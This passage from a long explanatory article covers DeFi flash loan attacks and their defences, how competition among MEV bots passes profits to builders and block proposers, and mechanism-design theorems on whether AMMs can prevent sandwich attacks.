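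A contract can also take prices from a service that collects them elsewhere and posts them to the blockchain. An attacker's purchases during a transaction don't affect a price the service has already posted. But users then have to trust the service and the software that delivers its messages. In 2026 an attacker forged a price update to Hydration, a lending and trading platform, so that a small amount of collateral appeared to be worth billions of dollars. The attacker borrowed about $2.23 million against it, according to White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*.

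If a protocol counts votes by the tokens people held at an earlier block, tokens borrowed today carry no votes. But people who have since sold their tokens can still vote with them, while the buyers can't. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes weighting votes by holdings over a period, which also makes it harder to gain influence with an ordinary loan of a few days. Other protocols lock tokens for the whole voting period, so voters can't sell if the price drops.

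In 2020 Compound made every approved change wait two days before it took effect, and MakerDAO introduced a 24-hour wait. A delay doesn't necessarily stop borrowed tokens from winning a vote, but the attacker has to repay the loan before collecting anything, and everyone else has time to cancel the change or withdraw their money. Urgent bug fixes have to wait too, which is why Beanstalk had an emergency route that avoided the delay.

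Protocols that need to respond quickly often give emergency powers to a small group. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) finds that response speed depends on who has the authority to act, and recommends small groups of signers or delegates for protocols exposed to flash loans. Such a group still can't interrupt a transaction, so at best it limits what happens afterwards. After the attack, Beanstalk replaced its on-chain voting with a wallet controlled by several community members, which gave up much of the decentralisation that the voting was meant to provide.

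Qureshi also considers a general rule that any action involving a lot of money must span two blocks, with the funds locked in between. The rule would stop flash loan attacks, but legitimate users could no longer safely combine several steps in one transaction.

### Were flash loans really to blame?

Anyone with 7,500 ETH could have carried out the second bZx attack without a flash loan, and the trader who drained the exchange Mango Markets in 2022 by inflating a price didn't use one. Defenders of flash loans therefore blame protocols that aren't safe against rich users. Qureshi agrees that such protocols are negligent, but he points out that rich people and people who can find flaws in smart contracts are mostly different people. A flash loan also protects the attacker's own money, because exchanges may refuse coins they can trace to an attack but don't blacklist a lending pool for lending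 to the attacker.

The repairs have the same limit, which is that an attacker with enough money can still hold a false price for several blocks or buy votes before the count. But they make the attacker raise real capital again and put it at risk, so the amount of money an attack needs is once more a meaningful defence.

Most flash loans have nothing to do with attacks. Qin and colleagues found that most of the 5,616 flash loans Aave issued between January and September 2020 served arbitrage or liquidation. In a liquidation, a flash loan covers the repayment that the searcher has to make before receiving the collateral. Borrowers also use flash loans to move a debt to a cheaper lender without finding the cash to pay it off. Mandin counts about 10 million flash loans in 2024, worth more than $2 trillion in total, though the same dollars can be lent and repaid many times a day. Mandin concludes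 that flash loans widen access to funds, but also that their users are highly sophisticated. People without savings can now run a profitable bot, but they still need the skill to write one.

### How much they matter now

The broadest count of the damage, a study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger summarised in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026), found 72 flash loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. That was 18 per cent of all decentralised finance losses to attacks in the period. The total is probably somewhat high, because it includes a governance attack, evidently Beanstalk, at its headline value of $181 million. Faulty program logic, rather than manipulated price feeds, accounted for 28 per cent of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and 55 per cent after that. Better oracles may have contributed to the shift,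 though they don't prevent logic errors.

Attackers now usually use flash loans to manipulate prices, as they did in 84.6 per cent of the 149 cases that Kou and Shen examined. Such manipulations have continued, making up 29 of the 159 exploits in their collection for 2025 and 30 of the 146 for 2026 up to October. The collection contains only successful attacks that volunteers later reproduced.

The largest recent losses have causes other than flash loans. Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026), published in early September, attributes that year's thefts increasingly to stolen keys, deceived staff and failures in the bridges that connect blockchains. Two thefts linked to North Korea, from Drift Protocol and KelpDAO, accounted for $575 million of the total. Recent flash loan attacks have been much smaller. One took $8.4 million from the exchange Bunni, which shut down in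 October 2025 because it couldn't afford to relaunch securely. EconoTimes' *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)* (2026) reports that another took about $1.01 million from an investment vault on the Avalanche blockchain in October 2026.

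## Why does competition between bots enrich whoever orders the transactions?

Flash loans let people without savings compete for arbitrage. When several bots find the same opportunity, only the first one in the block gets it, so they bid for that position. The bidding passes most of the profit to whoever sells the position.

The sandwich worked through earlier earned about $4,930 before costs. A second bot might spot the same victim but stand to make only $4,700, perhaps because its code is less efficient. If the first bot offers $1,000 for the position, the second can offer $1,100 and still make a large profit. The bidding continues until the price reaches $4,700, when the second bot drops out. The first bot pays about $4,700 and keeps about $230. If the two bots were equally good, the winner would keep almost nothing, however large the victim's order.

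Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *Searcher Competition in Block Building*, prove a general version that doesn't depend on the type of auction. They look for stable divisions of the money, in which no group could earn more by making a separate deal among themselves. Let v(S) be the value of the best block the proposer can make using the trades of all searchers S, and v(S∖{i}) the value of the best block without searcher i. In any stable division, searcher i's profit satisfies

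$$0 \le x_i \le v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})$$

In the example, the first bot can keep at most $4,930 − $4,700, or $230. If it insisted on keeping $500, the proposer would get only $4,430 and could do better by selling to the second bot for $4,500. The formula gives only the maximum, and an outcome where the proposer takes everything is also stable.

### Bidding in the open

The early bidding wars took place in the public mempool. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and each sender offers a price per unit. Miners usually put the transactions with the highest price first, so a bot could get ahead of a rival by resending its transaction at a higher price. Daian and colleagues named this bidding a *priority gas auction*. The blockchain keeps only one version of each transaction, so they ran six listening computers around the world for nine months to record the other bids.

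One of these auctions was for the Free Coin trade of November 2018, which brought in 0.79 ETH. Two bots sent 85 bids in under 14 seconds, starting at about 25 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). The bids included in the block came about five seconds in, at 134.02 and 133.76 gwei. The winner paid 0.0152 ETH. The loser's transaction failed but still cost 0.0045 ETH, because miners charge for the computation that a failed transaction uses. Together, the two fees gave the miner only about 2.5 per cent of what the trade brought in.

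The bots kept raising their bids for another eight seconds, up to 8,856 gwei. If the last bidder needed as much gas as the winner did, winning at that price would have cost it about 1 ETH, more than the prize. Bidding more than the prize can still be rational when losers also pay. The same bot's previous bid was 7,701 gwei, and losing at that price would have cost it about 0.26 ETH. Winning at 8,856 gwei would have left it with a net loss of only 0.21 ETH.

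To explain why bots usually paid so much less, Daian and colleagues model the auction as a contest between two bots that see each other's bids after a short delay. Neither bot knows when the auction will end, because miners at the time found blocks at random intervals averaging about 15 seconds. The most common network software also required each new bid from a bot to be at least 12.5 per cent higher than its last.

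A bot can respond to its rival's bids or raise its own on a fixed schedule. If it sees bids late, responding can work worse than raising blindly, because its responses are already out of date. Bots can do better still by cooperating, even if they never communicate. They take turns making the smallest allowed raise, and if one breaks the pattern, the other immediately bids so high that no profit remains. With bids 0.4 seconds apart and a delay of 0.1 seconds, roughly what Daian and colleagues measured, neither bot gains by breaking the pattern. Typical raises converged on 12.5 to 15 per cent over time, though the researchers don't claim that the bots were following this exact strategy.

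Across 138,948 arbitrages, the winning bot kept a median of 65 per cent of the revenue. This somewhat overstates what bots keep when they compete, because it excludes fees on failed attempts and most of the trades attracted no rival. But even in contested auctions, winners kept most of the revenue on average, so competition was still far from eliminating their profits.

Other users also paid for these auctions, because failed bot transactions took up block space and the bidding raised gas prices for everyone. Mancino and Sevim add that some bots deliberately filled blocks to delay their competitors. Weintraub, Torres and colleagues (2022), in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, found that gas prices dropped steeply in April 2021, soon after many bots had moved their bidding to a private channel. Prices rose again from September as bots used the channel less. This is only a correlation, but private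 bidding plausibly lowered prices, since ordinary users no longer had to outbid bots competing for an arbitrage.

### Sealed bids

Flashbots ran that private channel. Searchers sent it their transactions with a bid attached and could not see one another's bids. A losing bid never reached the blockchain, so the searcher paid nothing for it.

Daian and colleagues had already explained why this might not help searchers. Suppose two equally capable bots submit sealed bids for a prize of $1, in steps of ε. If one bids less than 1 − ε, the other can win by bidding one step more, so both end up bidding 1 − ε. Each wins half the time and expects to earn ε/2. The tacit cooperation of the open auctions also breaks down, because a bot can't punish a rival's high bid if it learns of the bid only after the auction.

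Weintraub and colleagues compared sandwiches sent through Flashbots with all others between May 2020 and March 2022. Outside Flashbots, searchers made an average of 0.13 ETH per sandwich and miners made 0.048 ETH, so searchers received about 73 per cent of the combined average. Through Flashbots, searchers made 0.02 ETH and miners made 0.125 ETH, which reduced the searchers' share to about 14 per cent. Weintraub and colleagues attribute the difference to sealed bids, because searchers who can't see competing bids offer more to be safe. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auction type, because competition also grew over the period and some of the outside sandwiches went through other private channels.

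### From searcher to builder to proposer

Most proposers now buy their blocks from specialist *builders*. A searcher sends a trade to one or more builders with a tip for including it. Each builder assembles the most valuable block it can and offers the proposer a payment for using it, and the proposer takes the highest offer. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) explains that searchers have to share their profits with builders to get into a block, and builders have to share theirs with the proposer to win the auction. The proposer doesn't have to share with anyone, because nobody else can add a block in that 12-second slot.

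Wu and colleagues report that from August 2023 to March 2025, the three largest builders paid proposers about $826 million and kept about $169 million, so proposers received 83 per cent of the total. These sums include ordinary users' tips as well as MEV. The proposers' share also depends on competition among builders, which may have weakened, since one builder made about half of all blocks in May 2026.

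*Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) analysed 577,264 arbitrages between decentralised exchanges, almost all from 2023. These brought in $37.8 million, of which searchers kept $8.9 million. They spent the rest on tips and the base fee, a charge that Ethereum destroys.

| Type of MEV | Period | Source | Share searchers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage on decentralised exchanges | 2017–2019 | Daian and colleagues | 65% (median) |
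| Sandwiches outside Flashbots | May 2020 – Mar 2022 | Weintraub and colleagues | about 73% |
| Sandwiches through Flashbots | Feb 2021 – Mar 2022 | Weintraub and colleagues | about 14% |
| Arbitrage on decentralised exchanges | 2023 | Sarenche and Liu | 23% |
| Arbitrage with centralised exchanges | Aug 2023 – Mar 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 39% |
| Sandwiches on private orders, two bots | 2024 | Heimbach and colleagues | 14% and 47% |
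| Sandwiches on private orders, two bots | into 2026 | Heimbach and colleagues | 63% and 70% |

These shares aren't strictly comparable. The 39 per cent is the searchers' total profit divided by their revenue after base fees, while most of the others count base fees as a cost. The fall from 65 to 23 per cent for arbitrage on decentralised exchanges is still large, and it is what we would expect from the bidding argument as more bots compete in sealed auctions.

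If builders shared the tips from centralised-exchange arbitrage with proposers in the same proportion as their other income, searchers would keep 39 cents of each dollar of arbitrage revenue, builders would get 10 and proposers 51. The real split probably differs, because some searchers and builders have the same owners.

### When the finder keeps the money

Mamageishvili and colleagues also work out how common an opportunity has to be before competition takes all the profit. Suppose each of n searchers has probability p of finding it, independently of the rest, and all would make the same amount from it. If p is above

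$$\frac{2 \log n}{n}$$

and there are fewer opportunities than searchers, then in a large market at least two searchers almost certainly find every opportunity, and the proposer gets everything. If p is nearer 1/n, there is a good chance that only one searcher finds it, and that searcher could keep the whole amount.

So the party that orders the transactions collects the profit from easily found MEV, although searchers can profit from scarce information they hold. That party collects only if rival searchers can make about the same profit from the opportunity and bid against each other instead of colluding. It must also be free to take the best offer.

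With 125 active searchers, the threshold is about 7.7 per cent. Mamageishvili and colleagues put p at only about 1 per cent, using a rough estimate of how often searchers' trades clash. At that rate, about half of the opportunities found would have just one finder. One possible reason searchers still keep so little is that a lone finder in a sealed auction doesn't know that nobody else is bidding. Another is that the more valuable opportunities may be easier to find.

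One test of the theory uses a Flashbots service that gives searchers partial information about users' private orders. Between September 2023 and February 2024, proposers and users received more money from orders that attracted more bids. This is weak evidence for the theory because the test measures the amount proposers and users received, not their share. A more valuable opportunity would attract more bids and pay them more even if searchers always kept the same fraction.

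Sarenche and Liu offer a better test because they compare strategies within the same market. They separate 74 selective trading contracts, which made few trades but earned a high average profit on each, from 88 that traded in bulk.

| | Selective | High-volume |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 3,323 | 510,620 |
| Average profit per trade | $374.74 | $12.79 |
| Share of revenue kept, whole group | 76% | 23% |
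| Share kept by the median top earner | 71% | 18% |
| Share kept by the median low earner | 36% | 1% |

Even the low earners among the selective contracts kept a larger share than the top earners among the high-volume ones. Sarenche and Liu take this as a sign that fewer searchers compete for the selective trades, presumably because the strategies are harder to find or copy. The comparison is a little circular, since they chose the selective group by its high profit per trade. Their data also contains no failed bids, so they couldn't directly measure how many competitors each group faced.

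Exclusive access to orders should have a similar effect. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwich attacks on privately sent trades in November and December 2024. The attackers made $293,786, and one of them carried out most of the attacks. Over a longer period, Heimbach and colleagues found seven bots that specialised in these attacks and operated almost entirely one after another, with each handover taking less than a week. Bots competing for the same orders would overlap, so this looks more like one privileged position changing hands, or one operator changing contracts.

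But two of these bots paid 86 and 53 per cent of their gross profit in fees in 2024, which is a lot for an attacker with little competition. The two active into 2026 paid only 37 and 30 per cent. Heimbach and colleagues think falling Ethereum fees probably explain the difference. Exclusive access protects a searcher from rival bids, but the searcher still has to pay ordinary network fees, and whoever provides the access may want a share of the profit.

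### Arbitrage with centralised exchanges

The largest measured exception is arbitrage between decentralised exchanges and centralised ones. A searcher needs funds on both exchanges, fast connections, and a good estimate of where the price will be a second or two after the block. A flash loan can't finance the whole trade, because half of it happens off the blockchain.

Wu and colleagues identified these arbitrages as private trades that were the first in their direction in a pool and exchanged tokens listed on a major exchange, excluding sandwiches and other known types of MEV. To estimate the profit, they valued each searcher's trades at Binance prices every half second, from one second before the block to ten seconds after. They then assumed that each searcher made the offsetting trades when its median return peaked, which was half a second after the block time for the firm SCP and a second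 and a half after for the firm Wintermute. These profits are upper estimates, because the calculation leaves out the effect of the searcher's own trading on Binance's price.

The searchers traded $241.7 billion to earn their estimated $233.8 million in revenue, a return of just under 0.1 per cent. Three of them earned $170.8 million of that, about 73 per cent, and their share had reached about 90 per cent by early 2025. The number of active major searchers fell from 23 to 11 over the same 19 months.

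| Searcher | Connection to a builder | Revenue | Tips to builders | Median share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | Integrated with rsync | $71.4m | $47.1m | 20.9% |
| SCP | Integrated with beaverbuild | $71.1m | $57.4m | 18.5% |
| "Kayle" | Sends 52% of volume to Titan | $28.3m | $16.0m | 27.9% |
| "Shen" | None apparent | $18.1m | $6.3m | 53.2% |
| "Karma" | None apparent | $3.0m | $0.5m | 71.2% |

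(The names in quotation marks are labels for anonymous searchers.)

The biggest firms keep the smallest share, even though they presumably have the best information. One reason is that they compete with each other in the most heavily traded tokens, where nearly 90 per cent of trades return less than 0.2 per cent before fees and tips. Many of the smaller searchers trade obscure tokens, where typical returns are 0.2 to 1.2 per cent on smaller amounts.

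Joint ownership is the other reason. When SCP's trades go into beaverbuild's blocks, SCP hands over nearly 90 per cent of its revenue, but the money stays within the business that owns both. The high tip lets beaverbuild bid more for the block, and if it wins, SCP's trade goes through. beaverbuild doesn't pass all of its income on to proposers. It made $66.7 million in profit as a builder, from all sources, while SCP made $11.1 million from trades in beaverbuild's blocks. Wintermute and rsync earned more from searching ($14.8 million) than from building ($9.7 million).

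Some searchers may have similar arrangements without joint ownership. One, which Wu and colleagues call Graves, sent all its trades to the builder Titan and paid $353,100 in tips on revenue of $173,400. Unless the estimate is badly wrong, Graves was probably getting something back. Titan made $92.4 million, more than either of its two main rivals made from building and searching combined. Wu and colleagues see this as strong evidence of exclusive deals with rebates. Rebates paid outside the blockchain don't appear in their data, so searchers may really have kept more than 39 per cent.

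## Can a public mechanism be designed to leave nothing to extract?

Competition between bots changes who collects MEV but does little for the users who lose money to the bots. Designers have therefore looked for rules that would leave nothing to collect.

There is a simple argument that no design can eliminate extraction. Somebody has to order the transactions, and as long as the order affects what a transaction is worth, the power to choose the order is worth money. Contracts also call one another, so a contract's developers can't foresee every way the order of its transactions will matter elsewhere.

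An example adapted from *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value II* (Chitra, 2023) illustrates the last point. Six trades are waiting at an AMM. Three each raise a token's price by $1, and three each lower it by $1. The price starts and ends at $100 whatever the order, but a separate lending contract will liquidate a borrower if the price touches $98. Of the 20 possible sequences of rises and falls, 6 touch $98. Whoever orders the trades therefore decides whether the borrower loses their collateral, even though neither contract has a bug.

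This argument leaves many questions open, such as whether a better exchange could make transaction order irrelevant. Since 2022, researchers have replaced parts of it with theorems, some of which show that MEV-resistant designs are possible.

### Fixing the order of trades

In *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules*, Ferreira and Parkes (2022) study an exchange where the block producer must order transactions by a public *sequencing rule*, and anyone can check the finished block against that rule. The producer can still leave out users' trades and add its own. Ferreira and Parkes ask whether any such rule can stop the producer from making a risk-free profit, which means ending up with more of one token and no less of the other.

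They prove that if the AMM executes trades one at a time and each trade moves the price, then for every sequencing rule there is some starting pool and some set of three user trades from which the producer can profit.

The proof uses a block with three orders to buy 2 tokens each and three orders to sell 1 token each. The rule can't take account of who sent which order. In any sequence, at least one purchase costs less than two of the sales bring in together, so the producer profits if those three orders are its own. The purchase made when the pool is fullest always meets this condition. It pays a low price for its first token and a higher one for its second. A counting argument shows that at least two sales happen when the pool holds at least 2 fewer tokens than it did before that purchase, so each of them earns at least the higher price.

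Here is one such sequence, for a pool that starts with 12 tokens and $12 and charges no fees.

| Order | Tokens left in pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Producer buys 2 | 10 | pays $2.40 |
| Producer sells 1 | 11 | receives $1.31 |
| User sells 1 | 12 | receives $1.09 |
| User buys 2 | 10 | pays $2.40 |
| Producer sells 1 | 11 | receives $1.31 |
| User buys 2 | 9 | pays $2.91 |

The producer ends with as many tokens as it started with and a profit of 22 cents.

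This sequence obeys the rule that Ferreira and Parkes recommend, the *Greedy Sequencing Rule*. While both purchases and sales are waiting, the next trade must be a purchase if the pool holds at least as many tokens as it did at the start of the block, and a sale if it holds fewer. Once only purchases or only sales are left, the producer can order them freely. The rule prevents a simple sandwich because the producer's opening purchase leaves the pool with fewer tokens than it started with, so a sale must come next. The only sale available is the producer's own, which undoes the purchase before the victim trades. With one user trade in the block, the producer can't make a risk-free profit. Ferreira and Parkes leave the case of two user trades open.

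They also prove that each user in the block either gets a price at least as good as they would have got alone in it, or gets a worse price without the producer gaining from their inclusion. In the table, the last buyer pays more than $2.40 only because another user bought first. The seller receives $1.09, more than the $0.92 they would have received alone. But if the producer had stayed out, the rule would have put that sale right after the first user's purchase and the seller would have received $1.31, so the producer's 22 cents came from the seller even though the guarantee held.

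The theorem depends on trades moving the price. An AMM that always swapped at a fixed rate would give sandwich bots nothing, but traders would empty it of one token as soon as the outside price changed.

### Ordering by arrival

Another idea is to process transactions first come, first served. A decentralised network has no single clock, so in *fair ordering* protocols many computers, or nodes, report the order in which they received the transactions. If most nodes received A before B, A goes first. Suppose three nodes report as follows.

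| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | A | B | C |
| Node 2 | B | C | A |
| Node 3 | C | A | B |

Nodes 1 and 3 received A before B. Nodes 1 and 2 received B before C, and nodes 2 and 3 received C before A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but no sequence can satisfy all three. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Ordinary network delays can produce one even when every node is honest.

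Protocols are designed to make such cycles rare. Chitra cites research finding that these designs are vulnerable to denial-of-service attacks and can cost users more than the fairness is worth to them. He calls fair ordering by far the least successful MEV remedy in practice.

Even if all nodes agree, ordering by arrival permits front-running. Li, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *A Trilemma in AMM Mechanism Design*, point out that such a protocol ranks orders by when they arrive, not when they were sent. Suppose a user's order takes 80 milliseconds to reach the nodes. A bot with a better connection reads it after 20 milliseconds and gets its own order to the nodes 30 milliseconds later. The bot's order arrives at 50 milliseconds, so an honest protocol puts it first, as in the stock-exchange race. But a bot or producer can no longer censor other people's orders or backdate its own, which matters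 a great deal for the exchanges described below.

Chitra offers a more general way to judge ordering rules. Let f(π) be what the party in charge earns from arranging n transactions in order π. The measure of unfairness is the gap between the best order and the average one:

$$\Lambda(f) = \max_{\pi} f(\pi) - \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} f(\pi)$$

If the order of transactions makes no difference, the gap is zero. If the liquidation above earns $1, the best order pays $1 and the average order pays 30 cents, so the gap is 70 cents.

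A sequencing rule allows only some transaction orderings. Chitra proves that the rule's effect on the gap depends on how many positions the allowed orderings have in common, relative to a measure of f's complexity. The gap has an upper limit if they share enough positions, but must be close to its maximum if they share too few. AMM trades have fairly simple payoffs, so simple rules can help. Liquidations can be far more complicated because the profit may appear only under a few orderings. A single rule for a whole blockchain is therefore unlikely to suit every contract on it.

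Chitra says the results "suggest" that neither fair ordering nor auctions alone can mitigate MEV for arbitrary payoffs, which is a weaker claim than an impossibility theorem. The proofs cover only this measure and leave out censorship. With many transactions, the upper limit is only slightly below the worst case.

### Block producers with their own stakes

Blockchains also need a way to choose which transactions to include, usually based on fees. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design in a Post-MEV World*, Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden set two requirements for a fee mechanism. Every user should have a bid that is best for them whatever others do, and the producer should do best by publishing the block the mechanism recommends. Known mechanisms satisfy both requirements if producers care only about fees. If producers can also profit from the block's contents, no mechanism that ever charges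 users a fee satisfies both.

To see why, suppose a user's best bid leads to a $2 fee. The mechanism must leave the transaction out when the user bids zero, or the user would bid zero and save the $2. But the transaction might be a large swap that lets the producer earn $50 by trading right after it. That producer will include it even at a bid of zero, so the two requirements conflict.

Charging no fees doesn't work well either. A producer who earns no fees may choose a block worth $1 to itself over one worth $1 million to users. Bahrani and colleagues prove that a mechanism meeting both requirements can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the value the best block would create.

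They get around this by letting searchers bid, since a searcher's bid reveals roughly how much MEV a transaction offers. Their proposed auction ranks bids by the amount offered per unit of block space and destroys all the payments, so the producer gains nothing by interfering. If no single transaction fills much of the block, the auction secures about half of the maximum possible value. They also prove that no deterministic mechanism with the same protections for bidders, including protection against fake identities, can guarantee more than half. A user can pose as a searcher bidding on their own transaction, so the mechanism can rely only on the larger of the user's and the searcher's values, not on their sum. Searchers still extract MEV under this auction, but their payments no longer go to the producer.

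### Trading in batches

Chan, Wu and Shi (2024), in *Mechanism Design for Automated Market Makers*, avoid Ferreira and Parkes's theorem by giving up one-at-a-time trading. Their AMM settles all the orders in a block together, somewhat like the batch auctions proposed for stock exchanges, and the pool has to be back on its price curve only when the batch is finished. The mechanism works as follows:

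1. Ignore every order whose limit is stricter than the pool's starting price.
2. Add up the purchases and the sales at the starting price. The smaller side trades in full at that price, against an equal amount from the larger side, and the pool doesn't change.
3. The rest of the larger side trades with the pool, one order after another, until each order is full or the price reaches its limit.

Everyone on the smaller side gets the starting price, and everyone on the larger side gets the starting price or a worse one. So a bot that buys and sells in the same batch can't buy below the starting price or sell above it. That is nearly the whole proof that nobody can make a risk-free profit inside the pool, even if the producer can add, drop and reorder transactions at will.

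In the earlier sandwich example, the pool holds 1,000 ETH at 2,000 USDC each, and the victim spends 100,000 USDC. If a bot adds an order to buy 24.39 ETH and another to sell the same amount, the sale brings in 48,780 USDC. If the bot's purchase comes before the victim's, it costs the same amount, so the bot breaks even and the victim gets the usual 47.62 ETH. If the victim's purchase comes first, the bot loses about 3,850 USDC and the victim gets 49.36 ETH.

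A producer that genuinely wants to buy ether can still cheat in a milder way, by putting its own order ahead of other purchases or leaving them out so that it pays less. To prevent this, the mechanism needs *incentive compatibility*, meaning that nobody gains by misstating what they want or by sending extra or fake orders. Chan and colleagues prove that their mechanism has this property if the blockchain sequences orders by arrival and the producer can't censor them. The property holds even for traders fast enough to read other people's orders and place their own first.

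The drawback comes from the first step, which turns away a buyer whose limit is just below the starting price, even if the price falls below that limit by the end of the batch. Li and colleagues prove that no incentive-compatible AMM can serve every order whose owner would still gain from trading with the pool at the closing price. They therefore use a weaker standard, *weak local efficiency*, which considers only orders whose limits allow a trade at the starting price. Under this standard, a mechanism can leave such an order unfilled only if its owner wouldn't benefit from trading more with the pool at the closing price. Chan and colleagues' mechanism meets this standard.

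None of this stops arbitrage with centralised exchanges. An arbitrageur who can sell ether for 2,050 USDC on Binance can truthfully report that value and buy ether from the pool while it is cheaper there. The definition of risk-free profit covers only gains and losses within the pool. The mechanism therefore prevents sandwich attacks but not this arbitrage, which probably accounts for most MEV on Ethereum.

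### One price for everybody

Some batch exchanges give all traders the same price, which also defeats sandwich attacks because the bot buys and sells at the same rate. But Li and colleagues prove that a uniform price, incentive compatibility and weak local efficiency can't all hold in the same AMM, even if the blockchain sequences orders by arrival and nobody can send fake ones.

The proof considers two buyers with plenty of money. In an example with the same starting pool as the sandwich example, Anna will pay up to 2,200 USDC per ether and Ben up to 2,100. If a mechanism has all three properties and both buyers tell the truth, the equations in the proof allow only one outcome. Anna gets 46.15 ETH and Ben gets 0.73 ETH, both at about 2,098 USDC per ether. Anna gains about 4,690 USDC compared with paying her maximum price.

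Now suppose Anna claims she will pay any price for exactly 47.62 ETH. Weak local efficiency requires the mechanism to fill her order, which brings the average price to 2,100. Selling Ben any ETH would push the uniform price above his limit, so he gets nothing. Anna gains 100 USDC per ETH, or 4,762 USDC in total. She does better by lying, so the mechanism isn't incentive compatible.

A mechanism can have any two of the properties. Chan and colleagues' mechanism gives up the uniform price. Another design keeps the uniform price and weak local efficiency, and doesn't need arrival ordering, but traders can gain by lying. Li and colleagues also describe an incentive-compatible mechanism with a uniform price, which ignores all orders in one direction and serves at most one trader in the other.

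### Without arrival ordering

Li and colleagues left open whether an AMM could be both incentive compatible and weakly locally efficient on a blockchain like Ethereum, where the block producer chooses the order of transactions. *Tight Characterizations of AMM Mechanism Design under Weak Efficiency* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) proves that it can't. The theorem covers deterministic batch AMMs for two tokens that ignore traders' identities, never make a truthful trader worse off, and pass on to the traders exactly what the pool pays out. It applies even if the producer can't censor anyone and blocks have unlimited room. Ethereum plans a change called FOCIL to make censorship harder, but protection from censorship alone won't allow an AMM of this kind to have both properties.

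The proof first shows that any AMM with both properties must let the smaller side of the market trade in full at the starting price, as Chan and colleagues' mechanism does. This lets a seller on the larger side offer more tokens than they have, under several names, and use a fake purchase to buy back the excess at the starting price.

Suppose a pool holds $6 and starts at $1 per token. Two sellers each have 120 tokens, which they value at five-sixths of a dollar apiece. A buyer wants to spend $180 at any price. If one seller falsely claims to accept any price, the mechanism has to sell all 120 of their tokens. At the starting price, that would earn the seller $20 more than the tokens are worth to them. The pool's falling price reduces this, but two things limit the seller's loss:

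- The other seller, who is truthful, sells less as the price gets worse, which keeps the total loss below $6.
- The lying seller could use the trick to replace their order with two orders that each match the other seller's. The mechanism has to treat the three identical orders alike, so the lying seller would bear two-thirds of the loss. An incentive-compatible mechanism can't leave them worse off than that when they don't use the trick.

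The lying seller therefore loses less than $4 and gains more than $16. To make honesty worthwhile, the mechanism would have to give each seller more than $16 for telling the truth, or more than $32 in total. But at most $31 is available, because selling 180 tokens to the buyer creates a gain of $30 and the pool can add no more than $1.

Arrival ordering avoids the contradiction. The later of two identical trades can't move up the queue, so the mechanism can give the earlier one a better price. When the block producer controls the sequence, it can swap the two trades, so the mechanism has to treat them equally.

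The proof relies on sellers being able to use fake identities, overstate their budgets and lie about their values. Zhang and colleagues show that ruling out any one of these makes both properties possible, as long as the producer can't censor orders.

| Restriction | How the larger side shares the trading |
|---|---|
| Each user has one identity and sends one order | Equal shares |
| Users can't overstate their total budget | Shares in proportion to budget |
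| Users' values are public | Lowest asking price first |

These restrictions would be hard to enforce. Limiting people to one identity requires checking who they are, but blockchains let anyone open as many accounts as they like. A contract could make users deposit what they offer to trade, although they might borrow the deposit. Nobody can directly observe what price a stranger would accept.

*Otter* (2026), by Shi, Zhang, Chung and Li, takes a different approach called *surplus redistribution*. The pool still follows its price curve, but some of the tokens it pays out can go to the wider community instead of the traders in the batch. In the example above, each seller could secure $16 by lying, partly because the traders had to receive everything the pool paid out. Sending some of those tokens elsewhere allows the mechanism to reduce the reward for lying.

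Otter is incentive compatible for users and producers, including producers who want to trade, and it maximises the total benefit from trading. It doesn't need transactions to be ordered by arrival, but it assumes that producers can't censor orders and that blocks have room for every relevant transaction. Zhang and colleagues note that Otter's inventors also proved such a mechanism impossible if space is limited and the producer can censor. Who receives the surplus presumably matters too, since traders who expected to get it back might have a reason to manipulate it.

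### Hiding the orders

All these results assume that an attacker can read other people's orders before choosing their own. An *encrypted mempool* removes that advantage by keeping orders unreadable until the blockchain has fixed their sequence, so a bot can't see a swap in time to sandwich it.

But some extraction doesn't depend on reading pending orders. An arbitrageur can compare the pool's last price with Binance's, and a liquidator can watch for loans that have already become unsafe. Once the orders are readable, bots can use the next block to trade on the price changes those orders caused. Bots can also send speculative trades without seeing pending orders, as they already do on rollups without a public mempool. Users also have to trust whoever or whatever unlocks the orders to do it neither early nor late.

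Encryption also doesn't ensure that traders do best by submitting their true orders, because a trader may still gain by splitting an order or misstating a limit. Chan and colleagues describe incentive compatibility with encrypted orders as an open problem.

### Safe alone, exploitable together

The positive results for AMMs concern a single pool with two tokens. If two pools both use Chan and colleagues' mechanism, and one starts at 2,000 USDC per ether and the other at 2,050, a producer can buy a little ether from the first and sell it to the second in the same block. The producer makes a risk-free profit across the two pools, even though neither pool allows one when each is considered separately. Chan and colleagues leave guarantees across multiple contracts or blocks for future work.

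The blockchain itself can't easily fill this gap. Li and colleagues explain that the layer that orders transactions does so without information about what they mean in the contracts that run them, while a transaction's value can depend on anything in the ledger. They favour a division of work in which the blockchain provides general protections, such as ordering transactions by arrival, and each contract uses them to protect its users. This still leaves the informal argument's point about composability largely unanswered, because somebody can always launch another contract that gives old transactions a new value.

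Nobody has proved that every public mechanism must leave some MEV. Each impossibility theorem rules out a particular combination of properties, and an exchange that rejected every order would leave nothing to extract from its trades. Useful exchanges can already prevent sandwich attacks within a batch, even when the producer fully controls the block, if users accept that some orders will go unfilled. To make honesty the best strategy as well, an exchange needs a trusted way to order or include transactions, and sometimes must also limit who can trade or give outsiders a share of the proceeds.

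## What happened when extraction was moved into sanctioned markets?

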